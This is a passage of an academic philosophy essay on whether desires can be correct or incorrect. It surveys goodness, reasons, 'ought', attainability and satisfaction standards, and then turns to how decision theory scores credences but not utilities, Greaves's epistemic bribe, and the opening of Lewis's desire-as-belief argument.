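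Animals are a harder case, because a cat seems to want milk but it is doubtful that cats have beliefs about reasons. One could credit the cat with a minimal grasp of reasons, like its minimal grasp of milk, or deny that it has desires in the strict sense. Gregory takes a position close to the second in *Desire as Belief*. The typical role of beliefs about reasons includes responding to reasoning about means and ends, and the states of many animals only approximate that role. Those states are therefore desire-like, and human desires are not simply a refined version of them.

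Each of these replies is reasonable on its own, but together they exclude hunger pangs, some of Amy's craving and the cat's interest in milk from the theory. The standard then does not apply to states that most people would readily call desires.

Archer raises two further objections. The first concerns Sam, a psychopath who enjoys torturing small animals. Sam takes a course in metaethics, and the arguments persuade him that he has a reason to stop. He is completely sure of this, and Archer thinks that is enough for him to believe it, but he feels no empathy or guilt and has no desire to stop. If such a person is possible, someone can believe they have a reason to do something without desiring to do it.

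Someone might reply that Sam cannot have genuine moral beliefs because he lacks moral emotions. Archer answers that the belief need not be moral. Sam could think that he has a reason to stop because other people frown on what he does. Tabatha's case doesn't help Gregory either, since Sam's case has no familiar background, like the pain of dentistry, that would lead us to reinterpret his words. Gregory could still say that Sam has the desire but that it does not motivate him. Archer grants that some desires may be powerless, but sees no reason to think that Sam has one. This looks like a stalemate, because Archer stipulates that Sam lacks the desire and Gregory has to deny that he could lack it. It is hard to tell who is right, since a desire that never moves Sam and that he never notices would look much like no desire at all.

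Archer's second objection is about temptation. Suppose a man is convinced that nobody ever has a reason to do what is morally wrong, and that sabotaging a colleague's project out of resentment would be wrong. For a moment he is tempted to do it anyway, and the thought horrifies him. If his desire is a belief that he has a reason to sabotage the project, he has contradictory beliefs and is irrational. Archer thinks being tempted is not irrational, as long as one does not give in.

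Gregory allows for contradictions. He describes ascetics who believe that pleasure is never a significant reason but who give in to particular pleasures, and he suggests that their general belief conflicts with their beliefs about those pleasures. A review of *Desire as Belief* in *Mind* questions whether this explanation always works. In its example, someone who has been working in the hot sun finds a vat of creamy red paint that looks like a strawberry smoothie. The person feels strongly drawn to drink it, but knows that it is paint and is convinced that there is no reason at all to do so. Also believing that there is a weighty reason to drink it would be extremely incoherent, and people in this situation do not seem that confused. Gregory could say that the attraction is only something close to a desire, which would add another case to the list of exclusions.

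Neither objection refutes the standard itself. Even if a desire is not a belief, it could be correct exactly when the person has a reason to act on it. It might be an appearance of a reason, for example. Archer prefers theories of this sort, on which the attraction of the paint is a misleading appearance that the person rightly ignores.

### What ought to be

According to Lauria's theory, to desire something is to represent it as what ought to be. This suggests that a desire that *p* is correct exactly when *p* ought to be the case. This "ought" does not imply that anyone has a duty. In Lauria's example, we can say that cancer ought not to exist without blaming anybody for it. By this standard, a person who wants an innocent man to go to prison has an incorrect desire, because that is not how things should be.

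The standard seems too demanding for small desires. It would have been nice for Lauria to have the paper plane he wanted, but it is implausible that he ought to have had one. He could reply that something ought to be the case because it is valuable, so the slight beauty of a paper plane supports a slight "ought". The desire for the plane would then be correct. But the same desires now seem to be correct under this standard as under the goodness standard, and the raffle raises the same problem for both, since it is not true that Ruth ought to win rather than the stranger.

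Some desires feel more like demands than favourable opinions. Lauria and Deonna summarize a theory in which Daniel Friedrich describes wanting a cup of coffee as feeling that one *must* have it. Friedrich regards this feeling as a way of representing the coffee as good, but Lauria and Deonna ask whether it is not already closer to Lauria's "ought". Many desires may well include this feeling, but it does not show that one ought to drink the coffee, just as finding a tune irresistible does not show that one ought to hum it.

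A second difficulty comes from Lauria's explanation of why people stop wanting things once they think they have them. He suggests that norms lapse when they are met. If Sam ought to answer a question now and has just answered it, it is no longer true that he ought to. But a mother may want her son to be safe without knowing that he is already on dry land. If the norm that he ought to be safe has lapsed, her desire no longer meets the standard, although there is surely nothing wrong with it. Lauria leaves room for a weaker principle, on which only some norms lapse when they are met. People still ought to respect one another when they already do, because things are sometimes exactly as they should be. He needs this weaker principle if the correctness of a desire is to depend on what ought to be.

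### What is attainable

All these standards depend on the assumption that desire aims at something worthwhile, much as belief aims at truth. Velleman (1992) argues in *The Guise of the Good* that desire has no such aim. He starts with attitudes that treat a proposition as true, which include believing, assuming and fantasising. As in Archer's account, only belief aims at truth.

Desire, hope and wishing are also a family of attitudes in which a person treats a proposition as something to be made true. If desire aimed at the good, it would differ from the others by trying to get right what really should be made true. Velleman thinks the difference is instead that people can *desire* only what seems to be a possible future outcome, whereas they can wish for what seems impossible and hope for what seems already to have happened. He infers that desire aims at the attainable.

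Velleman illustrates the point with Anscombe's shopping list. A list headed "Things to buy" may record what a household needs, or someone may have written it to make a lottery bet more exciting. Both list things to get, but only the first is a good guide to what to buy. In his view, a desire gives a person no more justification for acting than a fantasy does.

If Velleman's proposal is turned into a standard, a desire that *p* is correct only if *p* is a possible future outcome. A man who wants to catch the last ferry, not knowing that it sank this morning, has a desire that fails this standard. If the ferry were still running, a desire to push someone off it would not fail. The standard therefore excludes desires for impossible outcomes, but it does not distinguish better possible outcomes from worse ones.

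Velleman's main argument against the view that desire aims at the good comes from perverse desires. Nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am", because the proposition is self-evidently false. If desire aimed at the good, it should be equally impossible to want something because it is bad. Yet people in despair or in a silly mood seem to do this, as does Satan in *Paradise Lost* when he cries "Evil be thou my Good". Anscombe tried to explain Satan's desire by supposing that he values his liberty and refuses to submit. Velleman objects that this "rather sappy Satan" still loves the good.

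Gregory thinks his view escapes the argument, because Satan may believe that he has reasons to do bad things. Velleman's own discussion of despair gives Gregory some support. A man who smashes crockery in despair does not think that doing so is good, or even that it will make him feel better, but Velleman says that it makes sense to the man in his mood and that he does it for a reason.

Someone who thinks goodness is the standard for desires can reply that people sometimes knowingly violate a standard that applies to them. A pianist who plays the *Hammerklavier* badly on purpose to amuse a friend is still playing it incorrectly. But the score applies to him because he is playing that sonata. The defender of goodness would have to explain what makes goodness apply to Satan's desires, and can't do so by appealing to what Satan is trying to do.

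The evidence for attainability is not strong either, and Velleman calls the idea "only an hypothesis". Lauria mentions that he can want to treat other people with respect while believing that he already does. Velleman could reply that Lauria wants to go on doing so, which is still in the future. People may also just use "desire" when an outcome seems open and "wish" when it does not, in which case the limit would reflect how they use the words, not what desires aim at.

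### What would satisfy the person

Uku Tooming's *Desire's Own Reasons* proposes that a desire that *p* is correct if and only if the person who has it would find it satisfying for *p* to be true. The person's satisfaction is different from the satisfaction of the desire itself. Someone who longs for revenge, gets it and feels only emptiness has a satisfied desire but, by this standard, an incorrect one.

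This standard works for the raffle, because Ruth would be pleased if she won and the stranger would be pleased if he did. It also explains why people can discover that they were wrong to want something only after they have got it. But it is harder to apply to desires for things that the person will never know about. A dying woman may want her granddaughter to have a happy life, but she will not be there to be satisfied if that happens. One could say that her desire is correct if she would be satisfied if she knew. That gives a sensible result, but it is then unclear why her reaction matters more than the granddaughter's happiness, which is what she cares about.

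Cruel desires may seem a worse problem. If Sam enjoys torturing animals, then by this standard his desire to do it is correct. A defender can answer that calling a desire correct is not praising it. A man who reads his neighbour's letters may acquire true beliefs about her, and they are correct even though he should not have them. Similarly, Sam's desire could be vicious without being mistaken. People who think it is a mistake to want such things will find this answer unsatisfactory, because the cruelty has no bearing on whether the desire is correct.

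### No standard at all

Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker reject the guise of the good altogether. According to Lauria and Deonna's summary, Döring and Eker argue that people can want to tell a joke while knowing that it is bad to do so, want to go to the kitchen for a drink without representing this as good, and want to watch a film without having made up their minds about its value. They also argue that evaluating something positively is not enough for wanting it. A person may think it would have been good if Mozart had lived longer, but can only wish that he had.

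They also find the Radioman example unconvincing. They argue that he would be no easier to understand if he thought it good to switch on radios, because the evaluation would be as puzzling as the behaviour. They suggest that he has only an urge and lacks wider dispositions, such as those to form plans and policies. Lauria and Deonna reply that a policy of switching on radios would be just as odd. They also distinguish being odd from being unjustified, since it might be irrational for Radiowoman not to switch on radios if doing so really seems good to her.

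If Döring and Eker are right, desires need not be evaluations, but they could still have a standard of correctness. Someone who goes to the kitchen without thinking about goodness might still want something that is not good, such as a glass of milk that has gone off. A standard can apply to people who never think about it, as the rules of grammar apply to small children. To show that desires have no standard, we would need a further argument that every apparent criticism of a desire is really a criticism of something else.

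A follower of Hume can explain what is wrong with some desires without calling them incorrect. Wanting the sour milk rests on the false belief that it is fresh. The person who wants to kick a puppy is cruel, and Sally is imprudent. Other desires conflict with one another, so nobody could satisfy them all. Each of these criticisms relies on a standard outside the desire itself. The Humean thinks a desire is like a tattoo, which can be ugly, unwise and offensive without being incorrect.

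The Humean position that desires themselves cannot be incorrect is simple, and disagreement among its rivals gives it some support. Almost everyone accepts that falsity is a fault in a belief, but philosophers who think desires can be incorrect disagree about what makes them so. However, people do say "I was wrong to want that", and they do not always seem to be admitting to a false belief. Sally can say it about a cigarette that she never thought was worth having. A Humean has to interpret this as a remark about her health or willpower, which is possible, but there is no more reason in the remark itself to interpret it that way than to think that the cigarette only looked good to her.

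### The standards applied to Hume's example

These standards give very different verdicts on Hume's man, who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched. His preference is plainly incorrect by Hazlett's second biconditional, since the destruction of the world is worse than a scratch. Lauria's standard should give the same result. It applies primarily to single desires, so to cover preferences one has to add that some things ought to be avoided more than others. The destruction of the world then ought to be avoided far more than a scratch. Neither verdict depends on who the man is or what he cares about.

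His preference is incorrect even by the egoistic standard if he will die with everyone else, because that is worse for him than a sore finger. But if the destruction will happen a century after his death, it does not harm him, and his preference is correct by that standard. If value is relative to the person, the result depends on whether his own comfort could have that much value relative to him, which the theory still needs to settle.

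Gregory's man believes that he has more reason to protect his finger than the world. If reasons depend on what people already want, this might be true of someone who cares about nothing else. But the review in *Mind* rightly notes that Gregory's view of desire fits poorly with that theory of reasons, since together they imply that people have reasons because they believe they have them. If reasons are independent of desires, the man's belief is almost certainly false. The same standard applies to everyone, but which desires are correct can vary from person to person, because a father and a stranger may have different reasons concerning the same child.

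The man's preference for the end of the world over a scratched finger passes the test of attainability as long as the world can end. Whether it can doesn't depend on him, so the test gives the same answer for anyone who has the preference. If the test is instead what he would find satisfying, the answer depends largely on his temperament. He cannot enjoy an unscratched finger once he is dead, but someone odd enough might be content at the prospect. Williams's standard also varies with the person, since it takes intrinsic desires as given.

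On the Humean view, the man who would let the world end to spare his finger may be monstrous and foolish, but his preference is not incorrect. Verdicts on beliefs do not vary in the way these verdicts on desires do. If the ferry has sunk, anyone who believes it has is right, whether they are the captain, a passenger's mother or a rival ferry company. Judging desires by what is good or what ought to be would be similarly impartial, which is why those standards have trouble with Ruth's hope of winning the bicycle. Her hope can be correct under the egoistic and satisfaction standards, but they do not imply that the preference for sparing one's finger is incorrect in every man who has it.

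## Why decision theory scores credences but not utilities

Decision theorists seldom take sides on what makes a desire correct. According to the textbook chapter *Decision Theory*, almost everyone in the field treats utilities as features of individual people, which can differ without anyone being irrational. If you want the Yankees to win the pennant and a friend wants the Mets to, it may be that neither of you has made a mistake. You can also rationally disagree about which team *will* win, but you can score those credences against the season's result.

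### How to score a credence

A popular measure of how far a credence falls from its target, the truth value of 1 or 0, is the *Brier score*, which squares the difference between them:

Inaccuracy = (truth value − credence)²

Ruth's credence in a dry Saturday was off by 0.8 and her friend's by 0.3. Squaring these errors gives Ruth a score of 0.64 and her friend a score of 0.09, and lower scores are better. The score for several credences is the sum of their individual scores.

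Measuring inaccuracy by unsquared distance would reward exaggeration. On Friday Ruth's expected distance from the truth was (0.8 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.32, and she could have lowered it to 0.2 without new evidence by becoming certain that the day would be dry. With squared distance, her expected inaccuracy was 0.16, and becoming certain would have raised it to 0.2. A measure is *strictly proper* if anyone with coherent credences expects her own to score better than any others. The Brier score is strictly proper, but unsquared distance is not.

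Now suppose that Tom has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and a credence of 0.6 that it will not. These add up to more than 1, so they break the laws of probability. If it rains, Tom's inaccuracy is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it stays dry, the two terms change places and the total is again 0.52. With a credence of 0.5 in each, he would have scored 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 in either case. He can therefore work out, without knowing whether it will rain, that his credences are less accurate than this other pair. Philosophers say that the other pair *accuracy-dominates* his.

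A diagram shows why this happens, with the credence in rain on one axis and the credence in no rain on the other. Rain is the point (1, 0), no rain is the point (0, 1), and the coherent credences lie on the straight line between them. Tom's point, (0.6, 0.6), is off the line. The nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), is closer than Tom's to both ends.

The general result goes back to Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) states it for every measure that is strictly proper and continuous. A measure is continuous if a tiny change in a credence never makes the score jump. On any such measure, if someone's credences break the laws of probability, another set of credences in the same propositions obeys those laws and is more accurate whatever the world is like. If their credences already obey the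 laws, no other set is at least as accurate in every case and more accurate in some.

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson object that accuracy can conflict with evidence. Suppose you know that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and your credences are 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. By the Brier score, some other credences dominate yours, but all of them assign heads a value other than 0.7, the only value for heads that your evidence supports. You might therefore reasonably decline to adopt any of them.

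The restriction to the same propositions matters too. Tom scores 0.5 with his improved credences, but he would get a better score, 0.25, if he had a credence of 0.5 in rain and no opinion about its staying dry. Averaging the scores instead of adding them removes this advantage, but then Tom could get a perfect score by being certain of some trivial truth and having no other opinions. Both objections presuppose that a credence has a target, and concern how to use its distance from that target. Whether a utility could have a target depends partly on how utilities are measured.

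### Where utility numbers come from

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern explained in 1944 how to obtain utilities from a person's preferences among gambles. Suppose Ruth prefers wine to beer and beer to water. She must choose between a beer and a gamble that gives her wine with probability *p* and otherwise water. If *p* is close to 1 she will take the gamble, and if it is close to 0 she will take the beer. At some value in between, she will not mind which she gets. If that value is 0.5, her utility for beer is halfway between her utilities for water and wine, so if we set water at 0 and wine at 10, beer is 5. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this method works for anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few axioms, one of which is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Such a person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

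This method requires Ruth to know the probabilities. Frank Ramsey had already shown in 1926 how to do without them. He began with a proposition that the person considers as likely as not and does not care about for its own sake. Suppose that Ruth does not care whether the next bus has an even number. If she is also indifferent between getting wine if the number is even and water if it is odd, and the reverse, her credence that it is even must be 0.5. Ramsey could use this proposition like a fair coin to measure her utilities, and use those to measure her other credences. For example, if cider has a utility of 7 and Ruth is indifferent between a cider and a bet that gives her wine if it rains and water if it does not, her credence in rain is 0.7.

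In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage derived credences and utilities together from preferences among acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world, such as Ruth's preference for a picnic over an afternoon at home. Ruth's credences and utilities determined which she should prefer. Savage reasoned in the opposite direction and proved that a rich enough pattern of such preferences determines a person's credences exactly, and her utilities apart from their zero point and unit.

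We called water 0, beer 5 and wine 10, but we could have doubled each number and added 30, which gives 30, 40 and 50. A gamble with a 0.7 chance of wine and a 0.3 chance of water has an expected utility of 7 on the first scale, compared with 5 for beer. On the second scale it has 44, compared with 40 for beer. Ruth prefers the gamble either way, and all other gambles also rank the same way on both scales. The two scales therefore describe the same desires, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

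We can learn about Ruth only from what stays the same on every permissible scale. Wine has twice the utility of beer on the first scale but only 1.25 times the utility on the second, so it is meaningless to say that she wants wine twice as much as beer. But the ratio of the differences is the same on both scales, because the step from water to beer equals the step from beer to wine whether each step is 5 units or 10.

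So no single utility number can be accurate. Suppose someone discovered that the true value of Ruth's having a beer was 5. Her utility of 5 on the first scale would be right, and her utility of 40 on the second would be 35 too high, although her desire for beer is the same in both cases. But beer is halfway between water and wine on both scales. That position could be accurate if ratios of differences in the drinks' goodness were also meaningful, and if beer was halfway between water and wine in goodness.

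If it was not, Ruth's desires would be inaccurate, but it would be hard to say which one. Suppose the true values are 0 for water, 7.5 for beer and 10 for wine. If we line up the two scales at water and wine, Ruth wants beer too little by 2.5. If we line them up at water and beer, her utilities become 0, 7.5 and 15, and she wants wine too much by 5. Neither description is better, because the mistake is in how her desires are spaced. Williams avoids the problem by judging a person's instrumental desires against her own intrinsic desires. He measures both on the same scale, so any change of units affects them equally.

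This difficulty does not arise for credences. If someone writes them as percentages, she also writes 100 instead of 1 for a truth. The two ends of the scale are certainty that something is true and certainty that it is false, and these correspond to the two truth values. Utility has no such ends, since there may always be something a person would want more. Not everyone accepts the numbers used to score credences, though. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Conor Mayo-Wilson and Greg Wheeler argue that anyone who measures accuracy numerically, and uses it in calculations of expected utility, needs a proof like Savage's that such measurement makes sense. They doubt that his methods can be used here.

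### What a utility number measures

Even if there were a corresponding scale of value, it would be relevant to Ruth's utilities only if utilities were the sort of thing that should match it. That depends on what a utility is, and people use the word to mean at least three different things.

Many economists treat a utility as a summary of preferences. On this reading, saying that wine has more utility than beer for Ruth is just a compact way of saying that she prefers wine, so the utility does not explain why she chooses it. The number could be wrong only as a report about Ruth, for instance if an interviewer misheard her answers. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argue that we cannot use theorems like Savage's to say what credences and utilities are, or to justify the rule that people should maximize expected utility. The theorems show that someone who satisfies the axioms chooses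 *as if* she were maximizing expected utility with certain numbers, but they do not show whether anything in her mind corresponds to those numbers.

A second reading takes utility to measure how strongly a person wants something. *Decision Theory* similarly introduces utility as a measure of how much someone values an arrangement of the world. In its example, you are waiting for a bus on a cold night without the $1 fare. A stranger offers you either a dollar or the toss of a fair coin that pays $2.02 if it lands heads. The toss is worth $1.01 on average, but you would sensibly take the dollar. If the dollar is worth 100 units of utility to you and $2.02 is worth 102, the toss has an expected utility of only 51. These utilities are meant to explain your choice, because the dollar gets you home and you want that much more than the extra money.

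Utility read as a summary of someone's choices among gambles can differ from utility read as a measure of how much she wants each outcome. Suppose that Ruth hates taking risks and wants wine far more than beer, but won't give up a guaranteed beer for a gamble between wine and water unless the chance of wine is at least 0.9. On the first reading, beer is nine tenths of the way from water to wine. On the second, beer may be much lower, and her dislike of risk explains why she demands such a high chance of wine. So even a claim about where beer lies between water and wine may be true on one reading and false on the other.

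Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, also treat utility as strength of desire, and they need it to have a genuine zero. They measure an act's value in a possible world by multiplying how much the act helps to bring that world about by how desirable the world is. In their example, a shot at a despot raises the credence of a good outcome from 0.3 to 0.4, and the outcome has a utility of 10, so the act's value there is (0.4 ÷ 0.3) × 10, or about 13.3. If we moved the zero point so that the utility became −10, the same shot would have a value of about −13.3. Konek and Levinstein reply that causal influence has a natural zero, since no act can do anything to bring about a contradiction. But utility would need its own zero, perhaps where a person neither wants an outcome nor wants to avoid it. Even without one, their recommendations about what to do would stay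 the same, because moving the zero changes every act's total by the same amount.

A desire, like a headache, may have a strength without there being a strength it *ought* to have. Reading utility as strength of desire therefore gives us a quantity but no standard for judging it too high or too low. The same is true of Jeffrey's measure of desirability if it records only how welcome a piece of news would be.

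On the third reading, a utility represents how good an outcome is. If the relation "better than" among outcomes and gambles obeyed von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for preference, their theorem would produce a scale of goodness whose zero and unit were as arbitrary as those of Ruth's utilities. We could then check whether the spacing of her utilities matched the spacing of the outcomes on that scale. However, a number that represents goodness itself is the target a desire would have to match, not a desire, so it is neither accurate nor inaccurate. Ruth's own utilities could be accurate only if they represented how good she *takes* the drinks to be. Defenders of the guise of the good think desires do represent this, and Humeans deny it.

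Decision theorists do not score utilities for accuracy, but this is not evidence that desires have no standard of accuracy. Theorists who use utility to summarize preferences have set that question aside. The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so no single utility number can be accurate, but the ratios between differences in utility still could be.

### When believing something changes the facts

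Direction of fit also affects how decision theory should apply to belief. The argument against Tom's credences compared two options and rejected the one that did worse in every case. This kind of reasoning can fail when a person's choice affects which case she is in. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that whether she passes or fails, she will have had more fun if she has not studied, so not studying looks better. But studying makes her more likely to pass, so she should not hold the result fixed when she compares her options.

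Beliefs can affect the facts too. Hilary Greaves (2013) described a case in which Emily is walking through a garden and sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse. They can read her mind, and each of them will come out with probability 1 − *x*/2, where *x* is her credence that there is a child in front of her. Emily knows all this and cares only about having accurate credences in eleven propositions, one about each child.

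If she believes her eyes, her credence in the visible child is 1 and adds nothing to her inaccuracy. Each of the other ten children then has a 0.5 chance of coming out. Her best credence for each is 0.5, which will be off by 0.5 whatever the child does and so adds 0.25. Her total inaccuracy is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If instead she manages to be certain that there is no child in front of her, she adds 1 for that false belief. But the other ten children will then all come out, and she can be certain that they will, so those ten credences add nothing and her total is 1.

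For credences in between, her expected total is (1 − *x*)² + 10 × (1 − *x*/2) × (*x*/2), which simplifies to 1 + 3*x* − 1.5*x*². This keeps falling as *x* goes from 1 to 0, so the lower her credence in what she sees, the better her expected accuracy. If rational credences are the ones that best promote accuracy, Emily ought to take what Greaves calls an "epistemic bribe". Most people think it would be irrational for her to believe that there is no child in front of her.

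Konek and Levinstein reply that the calculation evaluates the *act* of coming to have certain credences, when it should evaluate the *state* of having them. An act is good to the extent that it brings about what the person wants, so if accuracy is all Emily wants, taking the bribe is a good act. But a state of belief is good to the extent that it fits the world, and making the world fit the belief doesn't count in its favor. To assess Emily's beliefs, we should therefore hold the world fixed and ask which credences come closest to it.

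Suppose that Emily believes her eyes and so thinks that each child in the summerhouse has an even chance of coming out. Given those chances, the credences she would have if she took the bribe have an expected inaccuracy of 1 for the visible child and 0.5 for each of the ten others, or 6 in total. Her own credences total 2.5, so she should prefer them. Now suppose that she has taken the bribe and all ten children are coming out. The best credences in that world are certainty that the visible child is there and that the other ten are coming out. Their inaccuracy is 0 and hers is 1, so she ought to prefer them to her own. She cannot get them, because if she came to believe in the visible child, the others might stay inside. But Konek and Levinstein hold that a person is irrational if she ought to prefer another state of belief to her own, even if she cannot move to it.

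Konek and Levinstein take this idea from Anscombe's shopping list, which they read as an account of what makes beliefs and actions good. They do not think it can define belief and desire. They contrast beliefs with *actions*, as Anscombe does on Frost's reading. Desires serve only as the standard for actions, and they do not say what would make desires themselves good or bad.

They also observe that many acts, such as building the Large Hadron Collider or reading your sister's diary, affect how accurate a person's beliefs will be. Nobody thinks that respecting your sister's privacy makes your beliefs irrational. If failing to promote accuracy doesn't make your beliefs irrational in this case, it is hard to see why it should when the act is adopting a credence.

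The verdict on Emily after she takes the bribe needs an extra assumption, however. Her credence that there is a child in front of her is now 0. If she used her own credences to estimate their accuracy, she would expect them to be perfect, because under a strictly proper measure anyone with coherent credences expects them to be the most accurate. Konek and Levinstein therefore add a principle that in such cases she should estimate accuracy from what she knows about the objective chances rather than from her own credences. They admit that the principle is not fully general, since someone could design a case that rewards false beliefs about the chances. The principle is plausible for Emily, who can still see the child. But it makes the verdict against her depend largely on her evidence, and direction of fit explains only why the benefits of the bribe do not excuse her.

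Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, raises a more basic objection. The argument against Tom was attractive because belief aims at truth, and he was pursuing that aim badly. But someone who aimed at truth would care about the effects of having a belief, so rules that disregard those effects can't be justified as a way of aiming at truth. In Carr's example, your chance of managing a handstand equals your credence that you will manage it. If accuracy were the goal, you should become certain that you will succeed or certain that you will fail, since either belief would make itself true. Carr thinks a credence of 0.5 can be perfectly rational here. She accepts rules that hold the world fixed, but thinks they still need a justification. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, similarly argue that philosophers have conflated two projects under the name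 of epistemic decision theory.

Konek and Levinstein answer that forming credences is like choosing a birthday present that your partner will want. You could buy her socks and slip her a pill that makes her want socks, which would guarantee a match. Or you could pay attention to her and try to buy what she already wants, which might fail. The second way is better because the present is supposed to suit her desires, not the other way round. They say rational credences likewise secure accuracy by conforming to the world.

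The comparison makes Konek and Levinstein's view attractive, but it also supports part of Carr's complaint. The squared distance between a credence and a truth value is the same whichever of them changed to match the other, just as the socks match your partner's desire whether or not she took a pill. Accuracy as measured by the Brier score therefore has no direction. Direction comes in when we decide what to hold fixed while comparing options, and the value of accuracy alone gives us no reason to hold the world fixed. Konek and Levinstein have to assume, as a basic fact about belief, that only one way of getting a match counts. This claim about direction of fit seems true, but they use it to interpret the mathematics rather than deriving it from the mathematics.

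Their view also implies that some people cannot be rational, whatever they believe. For example, Alice's boss will certainly promote her if her credence that he will is below 0.5, and will certainly not promote her otherwise. If her credence is low, she should prefer to be certain that he will promote her, and if it is high, she should prefer to be certain that he won't. Konek and Levinstein accept this result and point out that practical choices can create the same problem. If a machine reads your preferences and always puts more money behind the button you like less, you will be wrong whichever button you prefer.

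Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, defend the pursuit of accuracy differently, by denying that the bribe makes Emily more accurate. Someone with credences about eleven children is also committed to credences in claims about several of them at once, such as that the visible child is there if and only if the first summerhouse child comes out. If Emily takes the bribe, she will be certain that this claim is false when it is true. There are 2,048 complete descriptions of which children are outside, and Emily's total inaccuracy over them is just under 1 if she believes her eyes and exactly 2 if she takes the bribe. Joyce and Weatherson prove that believing her eyes is also more accurate if we count every proposition that can be built from these descriptions.

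This removes the problem in Greaves's case, at least for someone who thinks that all these propositions should count. Emily might not care about the combinations, but Joyce and Weatherson reply that only practical grounds could justify ignoring them. They concede that other bribes may still work, and they have no general answer if, for example, Emily only has to lower her credence in a truth from 0.5 to 0.25 in exchange for knowledge about all the other children. Konek and Levinstein also note that, for any measure of accuracy, some bribe will work in some possible case. So counting more propositions can't replace Konek and Levinstein's distinction between acts and states.

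Daniel Singer instead accepts that such exchanges can be right. According to a review, *Daniel J Singer, Right Belief and True Belief*, he attributes our contrary intuitions to a rule of thumb that a belief is right if it is true. The rule nearly always works because a belief rarely affects the truth of anything else we are considering. This may explain why Emily's case feels strange, but not why people still find the bribe irrational once they understand exactly how it works.

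### Preferences written as probabilities

*Active inference*, a theory in neuroscience that Karl Friston and his colleagues developed, seems to remove the difference between credences and utilities. It describes perception and action as ways of reducing the mismatch between what an organism predicts and what it senses. Its models represent what an organism wants as a *prior probability* for each outcome, rather than as a separate utility, so the organism acts as if it expected the outcomes it prefers.

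Ruth's desires about drinks could be written as probabilities of 1/7 for water, 2/7 for beer and 4/7 for wine. The logarithms of these probabilities behave like utilities, and beer is again halfway between water and wine because the probability doubles at each step. Probabilities of 1/13, 3/13 and 9/13 would also put beer halfway but represent a stronger preference. The unit is therefore no longer arbitrary, and it affects what Ruth does, because in these models she weighs preferred outcomes against information.

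If these probabilities are credences, we can score them. Suppose Ruth gets water. The Brier score for her three probabilities is (6/7)² + (2/7)² + (4/7)², or about 1.14, and she would have scored better if she had given water a higher probability. But in this notation, a higher probability means a stronger desire. Nobody thinks that Ruth's desire for wine was a bad forecast, or that she should correct it when the waiter brings water.

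In 2020 Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press argued that theories of this kind leave important parts of thought and behaviour unexplained, because we explain what people do by what they want as well as by what they believe. Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer replied in 2022 that the conflict is only apparent. In models of movement, they say, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm and reflexes then raise the arm to match. They do not think such predictions need to count as desires. But they argue that in models of decision making, the prior probabilities over outcomes encode both what an agent wants and how much. They illustrated this with simulations of an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons.

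Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer seem to have the stronger argument, because the models of decision making use two sets of probabilities in different ways. Ruth also has probabilities for what she will drink if she goes to the pub and if she stays at home, and she revises these when she learns that the pub has run out of wine. The probabilities that represent her preferences normally stay the same, and she chooses the plan whose predicted results come closest to them, allowing for what she might learn on the way. A desire written as a probability is still a desire, not a belief, if the agent acts to make the world match it and doesn't revise it when the world fails to match. The distinction is harder to draw in versions of the theory in which agents gradually come to prefer whatever they usually get.

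## Lewis's proof against equating desire with belief about goodness

In active inference, a desire written as a probability is still not a credence in the thing desired. But the strength of a desire might match a credence that the thing would be good. Ruth's picnic makes this idea attractive. Suppose her utility is 1 for a dry picnic and 0 for a wet one. Her credence of 0.8 in a dry day then gives the picnic an expected utility of 0.8. If a picnic would be good exactly when the day is dry, her credence that a picnic would be good is also 0.8.

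David Lewis, a prominent defender of Hume's view of motivation, tried to prove that a rational person's desires cannot match beliefs about goodness in this way. He published his first proof in the 1988 paper *Desire as Belief*, which shares its title with Gregory's later book. He gave a simpler proof in *Desire as belief II*, first published in 1996.

### Voting against a friend

Lewis begins with a challenge to the Humean. Your department must hire one of two philosophers, Meane or Neiss. Neiss is an old friend, fair-minded and easy to work with. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane, because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. A belief seems to have moved you to act against your desires.

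Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others are cold. You feel enthusiastic about having Neiss as a colleague. Your desire to hire the best candidate involves no such feeling, but it is still a desire and can move you.

This reply is less helpful to the Humean if the cold desire always comes with the belief. Suppose every rational person who believes that hiring Meane would be good must want to hire Meane, and to the same degree. Then we could explain your vote by the belief alone. Collins (1996), in *Supposition and Choice*, points out that we could likewise replace talk of desire with talk of belief about objective goodness in all ordinary explanations of behaviour.

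The proposal that Lewis set out to refute is an equation:

V(A) = P(A is good)

Here V(A) is how strongly a rational person wants A to be true, and P(A is good) is that person's credence that A is good. The equation requires these two quantities to be equal, whereas Gregory holds that a desire just is a belief about reasons.

Collins explains why the equation uses a degree of belief in goodness rather than a firm belief about a degree of goodness. Suppose instead that Ruth wants something to degree 0.9 exactly when she is certain its goodness is 0.9. If she thinks a new road is equally likely to have a goodness of 0.9 or 0.1, she will presumably want it to degree 0.5, the average. This proposal then implies that she is certain its goodness is 0.5, but she is certain that it is not. Lewis's equation avoids this problem by treating goodness as all or nothing, so that all the degrees come from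 credence.

The equation also requires desires to lie on a scale from 0 to 1. Hájek and Pettit (2004) note in *Desire Beyond Belief* that we can always rescale a person's desires to fit if those desires have an upper and a lower limit. The same desires would violate the equation on another scale, so the proposal can only be that the equation holds on some suitable scale.

### Desirability as the value of news

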